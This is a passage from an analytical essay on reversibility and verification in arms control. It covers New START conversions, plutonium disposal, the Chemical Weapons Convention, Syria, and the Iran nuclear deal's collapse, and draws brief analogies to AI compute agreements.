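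Later American plans show how little it would cost to undo this work. In 2024 the Air Force estimated that it could make about 30 bombers nuclear-capable again for $4.5 million (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to convert the tubes back after 1 March 2026.

| American step | What undoing it takes | Cost | Time |
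|---|---|---|---|
| B-52s cut up under START I | Building new bombers | Hundreds of millions of dollars each | Many years |
| B-52Hs converted under New START | Refitting the removed parts | About $150,000 each | Until about 2029 for all 30, during planned maintenance |
| Submarine tubes converted under New START | Refitting gas generators and unbolting covers | About $1.1 million each | Several months, perhaps years |

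In February 2018, Russia's Foreign Ministry formally complained that the United States had left 56 launch tubes and 41 bombers out of the count after altering them in a way that Russia could not confirm, TASS reported. Russia also objected that the United States had left out four training silos. Russia's figure for the bombers may be higher than the Air Force's because it included aircraft in storage.

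New START required that a converted launcher be unable to fire nuclear weapons and that the other side be able to confirm this. The United States argued that the treaty did not require conversion to be irreversible, and that Russia could keep inspecting the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point and suggested filling the tubes with concrete. He then learned that the treaty's protocol listed removing a gas generator as an acceptable method, and concluded that Russia's case was weaker but still had some merit. By his account, the treaty lacked stricter procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of elimination under START I.

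The arms control analysts Acton and Vaddi think that the United States chose its method for the tubes in good faith, but that it would probably have objected if Russia had done the same.

The American argument depended on inspections continuing. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so Russia could no longer send anyone to check that the covers were still bolted. A step that is easy to undo reassures a rival only while inspections continue, and they may stop just when relations are at their worst.

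The Russian Foreign Ministry raised the matter again on 8 February 2023 in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), saying that the United States had wrongly excluded more than 100 systems. Less than two weeks later, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty.

The conversions gave Russia a legal argument for suspending its participation, but it probably made the decision for other reasons. The disputed launchers came to about an eighth of the 800 that the treaty allowed, enough for a real grievance. But Russia had complained about them since 2018 and still agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years. The ministry's statement of February 2023 was more about missile defence and Western weapons for Ukraine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia wanted the United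 States to end its support for Ukraine before it would resume participation.

Each side then withheld information from the other. The United States stopped sending updated data in March 2023 and notifications in June, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), but it still eliminated a few missiles under the treaty's rules in 2024. Both governments said they would voluntarily respect the main limits, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration*. The State Department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but found no large breach.

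In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never accepted the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. No negotiations on new limits had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

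After New START expired, the Air Force told TWZ that it could make every B-52 nuclear-capable if the president ordered it. Loading stored weapons onto bombers that are already nuclear-capable would be faster than restoring the converted ones. The treaty limited deployed warheads but let both sides keep others in storage, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto these bombers within days or weeks. If both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

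### Burning plutonium or burying it

The Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement was supposed to put weapons material permanently out of reach. The United States and Russia signed it in 2000 and amended it in 2010, each promising to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium they no longer needed. Rodgers and Williams equate the amount with 17,000 nuclear weapons, which fits the combined 68 tonnes at about 4 kilograms per weapon.

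Both countries planned to mix the plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel and burn it in power reactors. The minimum rate was 1.3 tonnes a year, so the work could take 26 years on each side.

Russia built a plant to make the fuel. The United States began one in South Carolina, but its cost rose far above the original estimate. The Obama administration proposed abandoning the project in 2016, and the Department of Energy cancelled it in 2018. The department instead planned to dilute the plutonium and bury it in a salt formation about 650 metres under New Mexico. It expected this to cost about $20 billion, compared with $49 billion for continuing with MOX.

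Burning plutonium in a reactor splits some of it and turns some into heavier isotopes, which make what remains less suitable for weapons. The remaining plutonium is inside spent fuel, which is so radioactive that people can handle it only behind heavy shielding. Dilution leaves the isotopes unchanged, so anyone who dug up the drums could in principle separate weapons-grade plutonium chemically, an objection Putin raised in April 2016.

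The difference matters less in practice than it might seem. The United States could hardly dig up tonnes of plutonium from a known site unnoticed. Russia can extract plutonium from spent fuel, and a skilled state can make a weapon from such plutonium. Each country also kept more plutonium for weapons than it had promised to dispose of, and a government that wanted more warheads would use that material before digging up what was buried.

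Russia had a stronger case on the wording. The agreement allowed methods other than burning only if both governments agreed in writing, and Russia had not agreed to burial. But when Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, Russia's conditions for resuming it went beyond a new disposal plan to demands unrelated to disposal. It wanted the United States to reduce its forces in the countries that had joined NATO since 2000, lift its sanctions and pay compensation for the damage the sanctions had done. In October 2025 Putin signed a law ending Russia's participation.

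Russia therefore had a plausible complaint about reversibility in both disputes, and acted on it when the wider relationship had broken down. If an agreement leaves the standard of destruction unsettled, a government that wants to leave can say that the other side broke the agreement first. The INF Treaty set detailed rules for destruction, and the two governments did not later argue about whether a missile they had cut up was really gone. Such rules would have deprived Russia of its best argument for leaving the plutonium agreement, though they would not have kept it in against its will.

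Rodgers and Williams draw a different lesson from six agreements, including these: more flexible agreements, with withdrawal clauses or end dates, last longer. That is plausible, but their cases provide little evidence for it. Nearly all arms control treaties have a similar withdrawal clause, so the clause cannot explain why some outlast others, and New START ended because it had an end date. The only one of the six that they count as working fairly well is the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections and was violated by the Soviet Union from the start.

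### Equal shares of unequal chemical stocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, set rules in advance for how weapons could be destroyed. It defines destruction as a process that converts chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for weapons. States can choose their own technology, but they may not bury the weapons on land, dump them in water or burn them in open pits. These rules would clearly have prohibited a chemical version of the American plutonium plan.

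Eight states eventually declared stocks totalling 72,304 tonnes, of which Russia had about 40,000 and the United States about 27,800. The convention's Verification Annex bases the order of destruction on "the principle of levelling out". For the most dangerous category, which includes nerve agents and mustard gas, this means every state must destroy the same percentages by the same dates. The table shows how much each state could still have held if it had destroyed only the required minimum, assuming its whole stock was in that category.

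| Deadline | Share destroyed | Russia | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 40,000 tonnes | 27,800 tonnes | 12,200 tonnes |
| April 2000 | 1% | 39,600 | 27,500 | 12,100 |
| April 2002 | 20% | 32,000 | 22,200 | 9,800 |
| April 2004 | 45% | 22,000 | 15,300 | 6,700 |
| April 2007 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When states cut their stocks by equal percentages, the gap in tonnes shrinks, but the ratio between the stocks stays the same until the end. An equal ceiling, like the INF Treaty's 200 warheads, makes the stocks equal sooner. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to reduce their chemical weapons to 5,000 tonnes each, but the agreement never entered into force. Equal percentages are easier to apply to many states, because a ceiling of 5,000 tonnes would have required nothing of a country that had only 1,000.

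The steps in the convention's schedule grow from 1% of the original stock to 19%, 25% and finally 55%. This is partly because states had to build and test destruction plants before running them at full speed. The annex also lists gaining experience and building confidence among its aims. But according to the theory of gradual exchange, shrinking steps are better, and this schedule left more than half of each stock until the last step.

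The timetable soon slipped. Russia was short of money and did not destroy the first 1% of its stock until 2003, three years late. In the United States, local opposition to incinerators led Congress to require other methods in Kentucky and Colorado, and the plants for these took much longer to build. By April 2007, when both stocks should have been gone, Russia had destroyed about 20% and the United States about 45%. Russia's remaining stock was then nearly 17,000 tonnes larger than that of the United States, a wider gap than at the start.

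The United States kept destroying its chemical weapons after levelling out failed, and it spent about $1 billion helping to build a destruction plant at Shchuchye in Russia. The most likely explanation is that neither government wanted the weapons. The US Congress had ordered most of the American stock destroyed in 1985, long before the convention existed. In an interview with Rodgers and Williams, Podvig similarly said that limits on plutonium production succeeded because neither side needed to make more.

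This limits what we can learn about AI from the convention. States compete to acquire advanced chips, and a rival with a large lead in computing power would be more alarming than one that was 17,000 tonnes behind schedule in destroying its chemical weapons.

The convention allowed members to extend the final deadline by up to five years, to April 2012. By then Russia had destroyed about 62% of its stock and the United States about 90%. In December 2011 the members had voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let the late states continue under closer reporting. Punishing them would have achieved little, since both were visibly trying to finish. Russia finished destroying its stock in September 2017. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, completing the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

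Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, stayed at the destruction plants while the plants were operating. Each possessor therefore had independent evidence of the other's progress and could tell a delay from a change of mind. That seems to have kept the programme going through 16 years of missed deadlines.

The trust covered only the declared stocks. In March 2018, five months after Russia finished destroying its stocks, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and had never declared such an agent. Destroying 40,000 tonnes could not rule out that Russia had kept the tiny amount needed for an assassination.

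### Closing, destroying or converting the factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with production before stocks. A state had to stop activity at its chemical weapons factories immediately and close them within 90 days of joining, but it had up to ten years to destroy the factories and the weapons. States therefore could not replace the weapons they destroyed with new ones. Stopping production before destroying stocks also seems best for AI chips.

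The annex applied levelling out more directly to factories that made the most dangerous agents than to stocks. It called for an agreed level of production capacity at the end of the eighth year, and states with more than that had to destroy the excess first.

In exceptional cases a state could ask to convert a factory to peaceful use. Unlike New START, the convention required that a converted plant be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any other civilian plant that does not handle the most dangerous chemicals. The members had to approve each request, and inspectors could visit for ten years after the conversion. States declared 97 factories in all. They destroyed 74 and converted 23.

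Any chemical industry could eventually make weapons, so the test requires only that a former weapons factory give its owner no head start. Negotiators could not have used this test for the B-52s, because a bomber built to carry nuclear weapons will always be easier to convert back to that role than an airliner would be to adapt. The test might suit data centres better. A state could convert a data centre to ordinary computing if the converted site were no better prepared for a forbidden training run than any other commercial site.

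### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The normal deadlines had already passed, so the OPCW set a much faster timetable. Syria had to disable its production equipment by 1 November 2013 and give up its chemicals by the middle of 2014. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014, during a civil war. Other states had finished destroying them by January 2016.

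The timetable applied only to what Syria had declared. An OPCW team checked the declaration and found gaps and contradictions that led Syria to amend it repeatedly. Ten years later, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised remained unresolved, and some involved large quantities of chemical agents that Syria might not have declared. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible.

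A hidden stock also becomes more valuable as others disarm. Suppose a state declares 39,600 of its 40,000 tonnes. While its rival has 27,800 tonnes, the undeclared 400 hardly affect the balance. When both have destroyed everything they declared, the state that cheated has 400 tonnes and its rival has none. Pilat (2024), in *Toward Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, warns of a similar difficulty with nuclear weapons, because checks would have to become stricter as numbers fell and experts know how to meet only some of the new requirements.

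In Syria, detection worked better than enforcement. The inspectors realised early that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find everything that was missing or force the government to explain it. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation. Suspending Syria's voting rights was a mild penalty for a government that had used nerve agents, and the convention's members did not impose it until 2021.

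Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities invited the OPCW in. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but in 2025 the OPCW said more than 100 others might have been part of the programme.

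## The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 and its reversal

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. It limited its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions that had cut it off from foreign banks and oil buyers, whereas Syria had given up its declared chemical weapons under threat of air strikes. Most concessions on both sides of the JCPOA were easy to undo, and by late 2025 the parties had undone nearly all of them.

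The deal restricted two ways of making material for a nuclear weapon. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share to less than 5% for most power reactors or about 90% for weapons. A state can instead make plutonium in a reactor, and the reactor Iran was building at Arak would have suited that purpose. Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful.

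### Who moved first

*Annex V*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the order of steps. The dates of the first two milestones come from Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

| Date | Iran | The other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | Begins removing equipment | The EU adopts a law and the United States issues waivers, neither yet in effect |
| October 2015 to January 2016 | Removes about 13,000 centrifuges, reduces its uranium stock and disables the Arak reactor core | No relief yet |
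| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | Accepts extra inspections | UN, EU and US relief takes effect |
| By January 2017 | Clears the remaining surplus equipment from its Fordow plant | Relief continues |
| Transition Day, due October 2023 | Asks parliament to make the extra inspections permanent | The United States seeks repeal of its sanctions laws; the EU lifts more sanctions |
| Termination Day, due October 2025 | No new step | The UN closes the case; the EU lifts its last nuclear sanctions |

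Iran did almost all of its physical work before it received any of this relief. It cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. It also shipped 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of enriched uranium abroad, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2017). World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA* reports that the uranium went to Russia.

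Going first was less risky for Iran than it looks. The European law and the American waivers were ready and would take effect once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had finished, so neither side had to take the other's word that a step was complete. The agency gave its confirmation on 16 January 2016 in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), and sanctions relief followed that day.

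From then on, the deal resembled the earlier example of two states that switch their chips off. Iran kept most of its centrifuges idle while the other governments suspended their sanctions, and each side could hurt the other by restarting what it had stopped. Such an arrangement lasts only while both sides prefer it to ending it.

### What each side could take back

The reversal times below are rough judgements about how things stood in 2016.

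| Party | Step | Reversal time | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Extra inspections | A day | An order to stop cooperating |
| Iran | Enrichment limited to 3.67% | Days | Running uranium through the same machines again |
| Iran | No uranium at Fordow | Days or weeks | Feeding gas to centrifuges still installed there |
| Iran | Centrifuges stored at Natanz | Months | Breaking seals and reinstalling them |
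| Iran | Enriched uranium shipped abroad | A year or more | Enriching a new stock |
| Iran | Arak core filled with concrete | Years | Building a new core vessel |
| United States | Sanctions waived | A day, then months for companies to leave | A presidential decision |
| EU | Sanctions ended | Weeks | Agreement among member governments |
| UN | Sanctions ended | About a month after a formal complaint | The snapback procedure |
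| All three | Frozen assets released | Impossible for money already spent | Freezing whatever is left |

Iran stored the surplus centrifuges in a hall at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, where the IAEA watched them continuously. Negotiators knew how to disable a centrifuge line more thoroughly. At one research line, Iran removed the rotors and injected epoxy resin into the pipes, but it did not do this to the thousands of machines in storage.

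The steps taken to block the plutonium route were more destructive. Workers removed the Arak reactor's calandria, the vessel that would have held its fuel, and filled the openings with concrete. However, in January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes like those it had filled. The inspectors could confirm that one vessel was useless, but that did not prove Iran had no replacement parts.

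Of the concessions to Iran, the released assets were the hardest to take back. US Treasury Secretary Jack Lew estimated in 2015 that Iran would gain slightly more than $50 billion in usable funds. Permission to trade was worth more over time, but it depended on waivers the president had to renew every few months. The US government promised only to seek repeal of the underlying sanctions laws, and only after eight years or once the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use.

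### How the deal produced a year's warning

Before the deal, Iran would have needed two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened this breakout time to a year.

A simple calculation shows where the year came from. The Arms Control Association (2024) counts about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% as enough for one bomb. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges, each of which does roughly 0.9 units a year.

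| Starting material | Work needed for one bomb's worth | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 4,800 units | 13 months |
| 3.67% enriched | About 1,300 units | 3½ months |
| 20% enriched | About 260 units | 3 weeks |
| 60% enriched | About 56 units | 4 or 5 days |

These idealised figures ignore losses and the time needed to rearrange the machines. They show that most of the work comes at the beginning, because a plant must process a lot of natural uranium to extract a little uranium-235.

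They also show why the deal limited both centrifuges and enriched uranium. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. That contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and a bomb's worth contains 22.5 kilograms, so Iran would have had to start mainly from natural uranium. Breakout would have taken about three and a half months if Iran had cut its centrifuges to 5,060 but kept a large enriched stock, or if it had shipped out the stock but kept all 19,000 centrifuges running. With both limits in place, it would have taken a year.

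Some analysts thought the official estimate was too high. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, put breakout at 7 to 13 months. The lower figure assumed that Iran would reinstall its stored IR-2m centrifuges, a second-generation model. Iran had about 1,000 of them, each doing perhaps 4.5 units of enrichment work a year, so reinstalling them would have roughly doubled the permitted capacity. The disagreement was about how quickly Iran could reverse the step of putting these centrifuges in storage, which the official estimate treated as slow to undo.

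Estimates of breakout time also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, where inspectors would almost certainly notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants. Making a working weapon would take more time, though Iran could do some of that work while it enriched the uranium.

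### Snapback and the expiry dates

The deal's snapback clause let a single government restore UN sanctions. A complaint first went through up to 35 days of talks. The complaining government could then notify the UN Security Council, which had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it adopted none, the old sanctions returned. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block the sanctions' return. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* exempted contracts that companies had signed before the sanctions came back, provided the business had been lawful.

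Iran had no comparable remedy. It could bring a complaint, but the only penalty it could impose was to stop carrying out its own commitments, and it warned in the text that it would do this if sanctions returned. The stored centrifuges, which looked like a loophole from Washington, gave Iran its own means of enforcing the deal because they made that warning credible.

The main limits also had end dates, most of them counted from January 2016.

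| Commitment | Expiry |
|---|---|
| UN snapback | October 2025 |
| Limit of 5,060 enriching centrifuges | January 2026 |
| Limits of 3.67% enrichment and 300 kg of material | January 2031 |
| Surveillance of centrifuge rotors | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 |

Snapback would therefore have expired three months before the first of the main enrichment limits, and more than five years before the limit on the stock. If the deal had survived, Iran could have broken the limits still in force after snapback expired without facing an automatic return of UN sanctions.

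### From a withdrawal to 60% enrichment

President Donald Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. He objected to its expiry dates and to the fact that it did not cover Iran's missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits. The United States did not use the deal's dispute procedure, and it restored its sanctions in two stages, after 90 and 180 days.

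The other parties stayed in the deal but could not preserve its economic benefits for Iran. The United States threatened to sanction foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most large European firms chose the American market over Iran's. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to under 500,000 by the middle of 2019.

For a year Iran kept to the main limits anyway. In May 2019 it announced that it would abandon its commitments in stages, about 60 days apart, unless the Europeans restored the benefits. Under Schelling's theory, small breaches should be met with small punishments, and Iran's plan was a fair attempt at this. But the Europeans could not restore the benefits, and the United States responded with more sanctions.

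| Commitment | How Iran reversed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kg limit | Exceeded it in July 2019 | Under two months after the announcement |
| 3.67% limit | Enriched to about 4.5% in July 2019 | About a day |
| No enrichment at Fordow | Restarted in November 2019 | Four days |
| Stored IR-2m centrifuges | Ran a first group underground at Natanz in November 2020 | Months |
| Extra inspections | Ended them in February 2021 | A day, under a law passed two months earlier |
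| Enrichment well below weapons grade | Reached 60% in April 2021 | Days after the announcement |
| Arak core | Never restored it | No reversal |

Iran quickly exceeded the limit on its enriched uranium stockpile because it had been holding just under that limit. Building up several tonnes took much longer, as the IAEA's quarterly reports show.

| Date of report or estimate | Total enriched uranium | Of which enriched to 60% |
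|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 372 kg | None |
| February 2021 | 2,968 kg | None |
| November 2021 | 2,490 kg | 18 kg |
| November 2022 | 3,674 kg | 62 kg |
| November 2023 | 4,487 kg | 128 kg |
| November 2024 | 6,604 kg | 182 kg |
| June 2025 | 9,875 kg | 441 kg |

Shipping uranium abroad thus set the weight of Iran's stockpile back by years, but weight became a poor measure of the danger. The 18 kilograms of 60% uranium Iran held in November 2021 made up under 1% of the total, yet had already undergone nearly all the enrichment needed to reach weapons grade. By June 2025, Iran had enough 60% uranium for about ten bombs if enriched further.

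Breakout time fell accordingly. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 2023 that it had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days (International Business Times, *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*). In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at probably less than a week. The International Crisis Group's Naysan Rafati, quoted in USIP's *JCPOA Five Years Later*, noted that the programme had also become much less transparent.

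Some of what Iran gained in these years was harder to reverse than anything it had given up. Its engineers learned to run more advanced centrifuges, and they would have kept that knowledge, just as a developer that deletes a model keeps what it learned from training it. State Department officials therefore thought that breakout would have taken less than a year even if Iran had returned to every limit. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* gives an estimate of months at best.

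The lost inspections also did lasting damage. Iran could readmit inspectors in a day, but they could not observe what they had already missed. Without records of how many centrifuge parts Iran had made since February 2021, the IAEA could no longer be sure that none had gone to a secret plant.

### The demand for a guarantee

Talks to revive the deal opened in Vienna in April 2021, after Joe Biden became president. Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again, but Biden could not give one that would bind his successors. A treaty would have been harder to abandon politically, but it needed 67 votes in the Senate, and 58 senators had voted in 2015 to advance a resolution rejecting the deal. Even a ratified treaty might have allowed withdrawal.

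Iran's negotiators looked for substitutes. In February 2022 Foreign Minister Hossein Amir-Abdollahian suggested in the *Financial Times* that Congress could at least make a political statement supporting the agreement. Press reports also described proposals to give foreign companies a protected period to finish their business if the United States left.

The most interesting proposal came from Iran, which wanted to keep its new advanced centrifuges in the country under IAEA seal. Western governments would have preferred to have them destroyed or sent abroad. Iranian officials called the arrangement an "inherent guarantee" because Iran could break the seals and regain its capacity within months if a future US president restored the sanctions. A president who knew this might hesitate to restore them.

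Sealed centrifuges would let Iran restore its enrichment capacity faster, whichever side broke the deal. Suppose Iran stored 1,000 machines, each doing 6 units of enrichment work a year, alongside the 5,060 it could run. Breakout from natural uranium would fall from about 13 months to 5½, plus the time needed to reinstall the stored machines. The United States would therefore have about seven months' less warning even if it had kept to the deal.

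It is doubtful that the seals would have deterred an American exit. Trump left the deal in 2018 even though Iran had thousands of centrifuges in storage, apparently because he expected sanctions to force a better deal. The threat to restart them restrains only a government that takes it seriously. Nobody tested the idea, because the talks stalled in September 2022 with other disputes unsettled, including an IAEA investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites.

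### Air strikes and the return of UN sanctions

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened new talks, and his negotiators came to demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round was due. The United States joined the campaign on 22 June and bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except a new one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

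The deal removed most of Iran's enriched uranium and left much of the enrichment equipment in place under inspection, whereas the bombing wrecked the equipment but left the uranium, which inspectors have not seen since. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March 2026 that the uranium was under the rubble. The stock enriched to 60% has already had about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a small hidden plant could do the rest, although neither the IAEA nor the US government has publicly described evidence that one exists.

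In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure. They offered to postpone it for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief, so the resolution failed without a veto. The old sanctions returned on 28 September, three weeks before the right to restore them would have expired.

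That deadline probably hastened the decision, because the Europeans would have lost their strongest threat for good if they had waited. Once they had used it, though, they had nothing left to withhold, and Iran later declared void an arrangement it had reached with the IAEA that month to restore inspections. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. They had made a similar objection in 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback after leaving the deal, and most of the Council had agreed with them.

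### The war of 2026 and a three-week truce

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil and gas. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that would end the fighting, reopen the strait and allow 60 days to negotiate a nuclear agreement.

The memorandum repeated the JCPOA's imbalance on a smaller scale. Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). AFP's *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* (2026) reported that the parties left the method of handling the uranium and a planned $300 billion reconstruction fund to later talks. Vice President JD Vance said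 on 22 June that Iran had also agreed to let IAEA inspectors return, according to The Straits Times' *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026).

The memorandum collapsed within a month, mostly over the Strait of Hormuz. Krauss (2026), in *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages*, traces the collapse to a clause on safe passage, which Iran read as letting it manage the traffic and perhaps charge tolls after 60 days. The United States resumed strikes on 7 July after Iran attacked commercial ships. Iran complained that Washington had also cancelled its licence to sell oil, according to Sputnik's *Iran Accuses US of Undermining Effectiveness of Memorandum* (2026). A week later Trump reinstated the naval blockade.

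Each government accused the other of breaking the memorandum first. An Iranian spokesman invoked the principle of "commitment for commitment", according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). That principle helps little when the parties disagree about what one of the commitments was. The JCPOA was more than 100 pages long and set numerical limits that inspectors could check. Disputes about its meaning contributed much less to its failure.

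### What Iran is being asked to give up now

By early December the large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but no direct talks were planned. Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 4 December that Iran wants the sanctions and the blockade lifted before any meeting, and that American officials refuse to make concessions to get one. Trump has said he will not decide his next steps before the new year.

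The United States has not made clear how much it wants dismantled. In October Vance called for "meaningful" cuts, but Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he had dropped the demand for zero enrichment or was describing a first step. Iran has been clearer about removal. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads its Supreme National Security Council, said in November that no enriched uranium would leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

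Dilution may be the most likely compromise, and it would be worth more now than in 2015. Diluting the 60% stock to 3.67% would raise the enrichment work still needed for a bomb from about 1% of the total to about 27%. Iran could reverse this by enriching the material again, but it would need a working plant with many centrifuges. Its known plants are in ruins, so that could take a long time.

Any such step must start with finding the uranium. The IAEA reported in November that vehicles were regularly visiting the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where it believes Iran keeps much of the stock, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran declared the new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 attack. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog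 raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

The IAEA has urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards restoring access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Former officials interviewed in Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* stress that success would depend on how much access inspectors got. Iran also has a new reason to refuse, because an exact account of where the uranium is would help anyone planning another strike as well as the inspectors.

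### Why the deal failed

Critics in Israel and the United States argued from the start that the deal let Iran keep too much. The speed of the reversal supports them, since Iran restarted enrichment at Fordow in four days. But Iran's ability to restart does not explain why it did so. It had stayed within the main limits for more than three years, including a final year without most of the promised benefits. Because the steps Iran had taken were easy to reverse, the collapse was faster and more dangerous once it began.

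Destroying the stored centrifuges would also have gained less time than it seems. Iran still knew how to make centrifuges, and it reached 60% enrichment with the help of IR-6 machines, a newer model than the ones in storage. A longer ban on manufacturing would probably have gained more time, much as limiting chip factories matters more than scrapping old chips. Iran might well have refused to sign a deal that left it without a means of retaliation.

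The ease of withdrawing the sanctions relief better explains the deal's reversal. One president granted the relief by waiver and the next withdrew it, with little immediate harm to the United States. The deal's snapback provision, which allowed UN sanctions to be restored, could punish only Iran. A more durable promise was probably unavailable in 2015, since Congress would not have repealed the sanctions laws. The negotiators could have made the relief harder to take back by delivering more of it as money or goods, but opponents in Washington were already attacking the release of Iran's own assets.

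Defenders of the deal say that it worked until the United States left, and they are right about compliance. Iran carried out the physical steps, the IAEA verified them, and breakout time rose from a few months to about a year. But an agreement also has to survive changes of government in the countries that sign it, and the United States left this one 16 months into the next presidency. Even if Trump had stayed in, the deal would have been tested again in 2026, when limits were due to expire.

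The second explanation therefore seems the strongest, with a qualification. Reversible relief made it easy for Trump to leave the deal, but he left because he thought the United States would do better without it. Iran's threat to resume enrichment could not keep him in the deal, since he expected sanctions to defeat it. Relief that Iran had already received and could keep would at least have given it less reason to retaliate.

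## North Korea: freezes, disablement and a demolished cooling tower

North Korea has twice stopped making plutonium under agreements with the United States, from 1994 to 2002 and from 2007 to 2009, and both times it restarted. Talks in 2018 and 2019 produced no agreed limits on its nuclear plants. In April 2026 the head of the IAEA estimated that the country had a few dozen warheads, according to BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026).

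Most of the bargaining concerned three plants at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. A fuel plant makes uranium rods, a small reactor (5 megawatts of electricity) turns some of the uranium into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant extracts the plutonium from the used rods. Together they can produce about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

| Attempt | What North Korea did early | What it received early | What the parties left until last |
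|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Froze the plutonium plants | Fuel oil | Dismantling the plants; completing new reactors |
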